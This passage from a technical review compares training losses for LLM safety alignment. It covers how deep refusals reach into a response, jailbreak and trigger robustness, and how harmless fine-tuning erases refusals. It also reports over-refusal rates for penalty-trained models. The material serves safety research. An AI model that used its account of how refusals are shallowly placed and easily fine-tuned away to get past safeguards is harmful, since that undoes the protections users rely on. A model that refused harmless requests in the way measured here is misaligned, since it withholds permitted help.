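The experiments trained instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback prompts and measured chat quality and reasoning. The next table gives the length-corrected win rate on Arena-Hard (a set of difficult user requests) and the average score on four reasoning tests, calculated from the published scores. CPO is a DPO-style loss with an added SFT term, and SimPO is one without the frozen copy.

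| Training | Llama-3-8B, chat | Llama-3-8B, reasoning | Mistral-7B, chat | Mistral-7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| KTO | 45.4 | 47.9 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| CPO | 44.6 | 47.7 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 37.6 | 36.0 | 27.4 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 30.4 |

On Llama, DPO gained the most in chat but lost almost five points in reasoning, and SimPO lost nine. BNF kept most of DPO's chat gain and lost less than one point in reasoning. KTO and CPO did better than BNF on reasoning but gained less in chat, so Mao and colleagues' claim that BNF reduces reasoning the least is true only of their combined ranking over chat and reasoning. The CPO result suggests that an SFT term protects general ability but also limits how far preference training can change the model. On Gemma-2-9B, the drops in reasoning largely disappeared,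 and DPO and BNF were nearly equal on both measures.

BNF also worked without pairs. When the researchers removed one response from every pair, Llama's chat score fell from 54.8 to 49.3, still far above the untrained model's 33.9. Training without pairs would be useful for safety data, but none of these tests measured harmlessness.

### Protecting the good response

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) address likelihood displacement in *BPO* and attribute it to bad responses being easier to make less likely than good responses are to make more likely. The model can lower the probability of a bad response by raising that of any other tokens, but to raise the probability of a good response it has to find the particular tokens that belong in it.

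Their method, Balanced Preference Optimization (BPO), changes what the loss measures. DPO adds the good response's gain to the bad response's fall, so a large fall can make up for a loss on the good side. BPO uses whichever is smaller:

$$\min\left(\log\frac{p(g \mid x)}{p_0(g \mid x)},\; -\alpha\log\frac{p(b \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}\right)$$

where α is at most 1. In the last row of the earlier table, the good response had halved and the bad one had become 40 times less likely. With α = 1, the two values are −0.7 and 3.7. BPO uses −0.7, so the loss is higher than at the start, and training works only on raising the good response until it catches up.

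Sun and colleagues tested BPO only on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 35.0% on five benchmarks before training, 44.4% after SFT, 41.0% after DPO and 46.7% after BPO. The 11.7-point gain reported in the abstract is over the untrained model. BPO's gain was 5.7 points over DPO and 2.3 over SFT. Most of the gain over SFT comes from one competition, where SFT scored 20% and BPO 30%, consistent with six and nine correct answers out of 30. BPO's best result also used a different outer function from DPO's. With DPO's function, BPO averaged 44.5%, about the same as SFT. Protecting the good response recovered most of what DPO had lost relative to SFT, but these results show little sign that the bad responses added much beyond SFT.

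### A separate limit for every example

A single penalty weight treats all examples alike, although some need a larger weight than others. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead set a limit for each example and let training find the weights. In their safety experiment, the model's probability of refusing must be at least a set value for every harmful request and at most another value for every harmless one. Within those limits, training keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions as close as possible to those of the original model, which is helpful but unsafe.

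Each example i has its own weight λ_i. If v_i is the amount by which the example violates its limit (negative if it satisfies the limit), the push is

$$\max(0,\; \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i)$$

where α is a fixed setting. The weight λ_i grows while the example violates its limit and shrinks afterwards. For example, with α = 1 and λ_i = 0.4, a violation of 0.5 gives a push of 1.4. If the example satisfies its limit by 0.1, the push is 0.2, and at 0.2 it is zero. Unlike BNF, this is a true stop.

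These limits apply to the probability of refusals, and the loss includes no harmful text. Training lowers the probability only of refusals of harmless requests. The experiment therefore tests how to restrain a penalty more than whether to penalize harmful answers.

Hounie and colleagues trained a Llama-7B model on about 12,000 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions moved from the original model's (KL divergence, where zero means no change) and the share of responses to a separate set of prompts that a classifier judged harmless. Safe-DPO is a version of DPO designed for safety.

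| Training | Change on ordinary instructions | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-DPO | 1 ± 1 | 47 ± 30% |
| Fixed penalty weight | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 71 ± 9% |
| Limit on the average, stricter setting | 5 ± 1 | 78 ± 30% |
| Limit on every example | 0.2 ± 0.08 | 96 ± 2% |
| Same, limits slightly relaxed | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 77 ± 2% |
| Same, limits relaxed further | 0.087 | 60 ± 1% |

Setting a limit for each example worked best by far. In the paper's more detailed results, the model trained this way refused 99.8% of harmful requests, and 96.6% of its responses were harmless. On ordinary instructions, its answers won 45.0% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would mean no loss. The paper also reports 78.6% harmless responses and a 15.7% win rate for Safe-DPO. That 78.6% is far above the 47% in the table, so Safe-DPO's results probably varied a lot between runs.

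The fixed-weight row is the closest to a plain penalty. Taken literally, its formula is SFT on refusals of harmful requests plus gradient ascent on refusals of harmless ones. Hounie and colleagues found that it pushed down refusals of harmless requests far too hard and raised refusals of harmful ones too little, as one would expect from a penalty that doesn't fade. An unlikelihood penalty on refusals of harmless requests might have done better, but they did not try one. The last two rows show the drawback of restraint most clearly. Letting difficult examples miss their limits kept the model closer to the original but reduced the share of harmless responses from 96% to 60%.

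A second experiment did penalize bad responses. It trained a small Llama model to decide whether to call a software tool, ask the user for missing information or say that it could not help. The limits required the right response to be likely enough and the wrong ones to be unlikely enough. The model's average score over the three decisions was 78.5 out of 100 with a limit for every example, 73.4 with DPO and 70.4 with a fixed weight. CPO, which includes an ordinary SFT term, reached 80.1. The chosen limit required wrong responses to have a typical token probability of about two in a billion. The test only compared the probabilities of supplied answers, so it would not show whether a model that met this limit wrote badly.

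### SFT and DPO on a small model

Pant's comparison on OPT-350M also included SFT followed by DPO. A reward model scored the responses, including 50 replies to ordinary prompts that tested helpfulness.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

SFT alone gave more harmless responses than SFT combined with DPO, although the abstract describes the combination as the best on every measure. The difference is two responses out of 50, so the safest reading is that DPO added helpfulness but no measurable harmlessness.

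The harmlessness measure is also fragile. A response counted as harmful if it scored below −3, and all four models' average scores were between −3.52 and −3.68, close enough to the cutoff for small changes in quality to change many labels. Empty or irrelevant responses also scored very low, so the test could count them as harmful. Pant blames DPO's poor result partly on training pairs in which the preferred response was as harmful as the rejected one. Restraining the penalty cannot correct that, because such a pair trains the model toward a harmful response whichever one is preferred.

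### When a plain penalty is still reasonable

There is little reason to use gradient ascent, even with an SFT term. A plain unlikelihood penalty with an SFT term is a reasonable choice when the model already tends to give the bad responses and these differ from the good ones at an early word. The penalty is then strongest where the model is most likely to respond badly, and it falls on few words that the good responses share. It also needs no frozen copy of the model, which saves memory or an extra pass over the data. PT-ALIGN met most of these conditions, and the penalty made its model slightly less harmful.

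The plain penalty barely affects bad responses that the model rarely gives, so NPO or BNF would be better for these if they need suppressing at all. For near misses, BNF has better gradients in theory, but a preference loss with an SFT term has a better record of avoiding collapse. Mao and colleagues note that adding an SFT term stopped DPO-style training from collapsing on nearly identical mathematical pairs, although it reduced the gains in chat.

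With any of these losses, developers need to read what the model writes during training. The model that could only write "when" would have looked successful if judged only by a falling loss or a widening gap between two supplied responses.

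## Whether the suppression holds for new requests, under attack and after further training

A model that refuses every harmful request in a standard test may still answer new ones, or the same ones under attack. In the one clear success for penalties, models trained with a penalty on only 100 harmful answers resisted attacks on unseen requests far better than models trained on refusals alone. Their advantage over SFT with better data is much smaller, and it is unclear whether it lasts after further training.

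### The first few words

The argument for a penalty starts from a measurement in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions. For 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, it measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The differences were much larger at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how a response begins.

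Beginning a response with a refusal is enough to make a model look safe. The pretrained Llama responded harmfully to 68.6% of the requests, but to between 2.1 and 16.4% when its response had to begin with a refusal such as "I cannot". But when a response already began with enough of a harmful answer, the chat models went on to write harmful content more than half the time.

SFT on refusals does little about this, because people rarely write examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. A penalty on a complete harmful response covers every token, including those after the compliant opening, so in principle it should suppress harmful text further into the response than SFT does.

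However, other methods also have this weakness. The chat models that Qi and colleagues measured had also received preference training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves under simplifying assumptions that both SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens, because a model that has begun a response already predicts the rest with confidence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to the way language models are trained, whatever the safety method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense.

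The proof does not carry over to the unlikelihood penalty. The pushes from SFT and DPO are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so they are small wherever the model is confident. The push from the unlikelihood penalty is p. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of .30 at the start of a harmful answer, and a word in the middle has a probability of .95. Gradient ascent pushes them down by .70 and .05, and the unlikelihood penalty by .30 and .95. The unlikelihood penalty should therefore have more effect further into the answer, but the most predictable words there are often ordinary ones such as "the", which the model needs elsewhere.

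Nobody appears to have measured how far into a response an unlikelihood penalty changes predictions, and measurements of other penalties go against the argument. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO and the NPO penalty, each used without SFT on refusals, changed predictions mainly for the first few tokens, while SFT changed them more evenly along the response. Their SFT data included refusals that follow a harmful opening, which probably explains the difference. *FalseReject* (2025) also reports deeper changes from plain SFT on responses with structured reasoning, although it measured them on refusals, not harmful text. Depth seems to depend at least as much on the training examples as on the loss.

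### From 100 harmful answers to unseen requests

The strongest evidence for a penalty comes from *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). They split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, evenly between training and testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and a model without safeguards wrote a harmful answer. The SFT models trained on the refusals and 1,000 ordinary conversations. Safe Unlearning added an NPO-style penalty on the harmful answers to the same SFT terms, so the comparison nearly isolates the penalty's effect. The training data contained no attack prompts.

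The table shows how often the models answered the 100 unseen requests harmfully, both when asked directly and on average over five kinds of attack, and how often they refused harmless XSTest requests. The DPO models also trained on the ordinary conversations. They used two values of β, the setting that controls how soon DPO's training signal weakens.

| Training | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, attacks | Mistral-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal |
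|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67% | 84% | 2.8% | 25% | 80% | 4.0% |
| SFT | 34% | 68% | 5.6% | 17% | 71% | 4.4% |
| SFT plus penalty | 1% | 7% | 7.2% | 0% | 4% | 29.6% |
| DPO, large β | 0% | 19% | 17.6% | 0% | 32% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 0% | 5% | 24.4% | 0% | 3% | 35.6% |

SFT alone barely protected the models against attacks, while adding the unlikelihood penalty stopped most of them. Results on new requests were almost the same as on the training requests, so the effect carried over. It also held for three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

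Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of harmful answers. An attack can reword a request almost beyond recognition, but the harmful answer stays much the same. In the models' internal representations, harmful answers on different topics formed a group separate from harmless ones. Many harmful answers also shared steps and stock phrases. After one unseen harmful request, the probability of a word in the opening "Here are some ways" fell from .23 to less than one in a billion. In a reply about business etiquette in Japan, "Here" kept a probability of .93, so the model had learned to avoid the phrase only in some contexts.

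The researchers also measured perplexity on harmful answers to the unseen requests. For Llama, it was 1.74 after SFT and about 589,000 after SFT with the penalty. They conclude that making harmful text unlikely enough is critical for resisting attacks. But attacks on Llama succeeded less than half as often after DPO with a large β as after SFT, although perplexity rose only to 2.2. Much of the protection therefore did not require harmful text to become extremely unlikely.

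Some of the rise in perplexity may also come from style, because the same model wrote the harmful answers used for training and for this measurement. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT response affected other ChatGPT responses regardless of their meaning. This concern applies less to the attack results, which depend on what the trained model writes.

The penalty worked less well on open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article built on false claims, where harmful answers can differ widely. In a further test on 16 categories of risk, it also failed to suppress some harm that was subtle or depended on context, such as biased judgments about people, where a harmful response can look much like an acceptable one. The study is therefore good evidence that a penalty suppresses blatant harm on new topics, but not that it suppresses these subtler harms.

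The other weakness is over-refusal. Llama refused 29.6% of the harmless XSTest requests after training with the penalty, compared with 4.4% after SFT. XSTest requests sound dangerous, though, and the model trained with the penalty gave detailed, useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions about subjects related to the penalized answers, such as the legal uses of a VPN. It scored 67.4% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, almost the same as the 67.7% after SFT.

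Training still required safe answers to produce coherent responses to harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusals but kept the penalty, the models responded with repetitive nonsense. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) had earlier reported that gradient ascent on harmful answers brought harmful responses to unseen prompts close to zero. The paper presented this as proof that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behavior, but said the harmless responses were expected to be nonsensical because the training data contained no helpful ones.

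### Better refusal data

SFT was a weak baseline in that experiment. After training on just 100 refusals, none of which followed a harmful opening, Mistral still answered 34% of the unseen requests when asked directly. Zhao and colleagues' SFT data did include refusals that followed a harmful opening, and SFT alone produced most of the reduction in successful attacks, with NPO adding only a little. The two studies used different models and tests, but the contrast suggests that a penalty helps most when the refusal data are limited. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since SFT nearly caught up with the penalties on most models when the number of safety examples rose from 100 to 1,000.

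The smaller gain in Zhao and colleagues' experiment extended to new requests. The penalty helped most against two automated attacks, which were tested with harmful requests from HarmBench, a source not used for the training data. The penalty also had little effect on general ability. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama scored 56.5% with the penalty and 56.4% without it, while Gemma scored 50.4% with it and 51.3% without it.

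DPO was not an adequate substitute for SFT on refusals in this study. Its average attack success rate on Llama was .251, compared with .215 for SFT, and the two were nearly equal on Gemma. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a safe response a lower probability than the original model did. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also found that DPO changed a model's internal activity less than SFT on refusals did, and improved safety only modestly. DPO easily beat SFT in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the ranking of the two methods depends heavily on the data and settings.

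### Comparing models from different developers

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) compared how easily adversarial triggers, pieces of text added to a request, made open models respond harmfully. Models whose safety training was SFT were much more susceptible than most models trained with preference optimization, although several of the SFT models refused harmful requests almost as reliably without a trigger.

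Besides their loss, these models differed in developer and training data, and some of the preference-trained models had also been extensively tested by people trying to make them misbehave. In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with SFT and with DPO, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work well, and they name scale and data as other possible causes of the overall pattern. The controlled comparison is a better guide to the effect of the loss than the wider one, but it covers only one pair of models, and neither used an unlikelihood penalty.

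### Making safety less concentrated

A model's refusals can depend on a small share of its neurons, and disabling these removes much of its safety training while leaving its other abilities largely intact. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to spread safety across more of the model. While training it with DPO on 1,000 response pairs and 1,000 harmless examples, they gradually switched off the neurons that mattered most for refusals, so the rest of the model had to learn to refuse without them. They switched the neurons back on after training.

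They then disabled the neurons most important for safety again and measured how harmful the models' responses became. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma-2-2B scored .71 before the new training, .52 after ordinary DPO and .23 after the full method. Disabling random neurons during DPO gave .50, about the same as DPO alone. Training on bad responses helped somewhat, but most of the gain came from training the model with the neurons it had relied on disabled. The full method also reduced harmful responses to ten kinds of reworded request from 41.6% to 13.2%.

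Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also retested the token-weighted version of Zhao and colleagues' loss on the same model. With neurons disabled, it reduced the score only from .71 to .62, and it reduced harmful responses to the reworded requests only from 41.6% to 35.4%. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 2% to 9%. Their own method raised these refusals to 4%, but it had an advantage because its training data included other harmless requests from XSTest.

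The study did not compare the full method with SFT on refusals with the same neurons switched off. That might have worked as well, so the results do not show that the bad responses were needed.

### After harmless fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, and this can undo its safety training even when the new data are harmless. The effect of an unlikelihood penalty might last longer if the penalty suppresses harmful text more deeply, but nobody appears to have tested this. The closest evidence, in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes from models trained with SFT on refusals.

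They took Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and gave two copies further safety training, after which neither answered any of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned the original and both copies on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca:

| Safety training | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's only | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Meta's, then SFT on 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% |
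| Meta's, then SFT on about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% |

Even about 10,000 safety examples gave only partial protection. These results show how easily a model can lose its refusals, but not whether a penalty would make them last longer. The fine-tuning was also harsh enough to lower all three models' MMLU scores by 14 to 16 percentage points.

Fine-tuning did much less damage at first when Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters instead of all the weights. Harmful responses from the two models with extra safety training initially rose to only 24.5% and 11.0%, but reached 58.8% and 31.2% with 5,000 harmless examples. Qi and colleagues instead made safety training last by limiting how far later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of a response's first few tokens.

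Suppression from a strong penalty may last longer under further fine-tuning. Further SFT raises the score of a very unlikely token at a nearly constant rate, so a larger drop should take more steps to reverse. Safe Unlearning lowered the probability of harmful text far more than SFT did. But if harmless fine-tuning restores compliant openings such as "Here are the steps", that may be nearly enough to make the model answer harmful requests again.

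### Suppressing text and removing knowledge

Lowering the probability of a harmful answer does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to write it. Zhang and colleagues describe their models as having unlearned harmful knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues describe the purpose of their penalty similarly. Both studies measured only the probability of harmful text and how often attacks succeeded. A model that kept the knowledge but learned not to express it could do equally well on these measures.

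The perplexity of 589,000 looks more like suppression than missing knowledge. Guessing at random among the tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000. A model that had never learned the dangerous facts would score far lower than that, because it could still predict the ordinary words around them. The penalized model did much worse than random guessing, so it recognized the text well enough to give it an exceptionally low probability. Its useful answers to harmless questions on related subjects also suggest that much of the underlying knowledge was intact.

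Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence about SFT. After fine-tuning on harmless data had undone a model's safety training, only 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful responses back to 0%. The model still had an internal signal for refusal, but the signal for compliance had become stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly controls whether the model's recognition of harm leads to a refusal, and leaves its knowledge of harmful content in place. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues the same about reinforcement learning, and warns that suppressed abilities can return with the right trigger.

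To show that a penalty had removed knowledge rather than just suppressed it, researchers would need a different kind of test. They could check whether the model can still use the dangerous facts in another form, or how much retraining it needs to recover them compared with a model that never learned them. The unlearning experiments with invented authors had such a comparison model, but one rarely exists for harmful knowledge picked up in pretraining. The difference between removal and suppression matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. A company that runs its own model can prevent users from retraining it, so reliable suppression may be enough.
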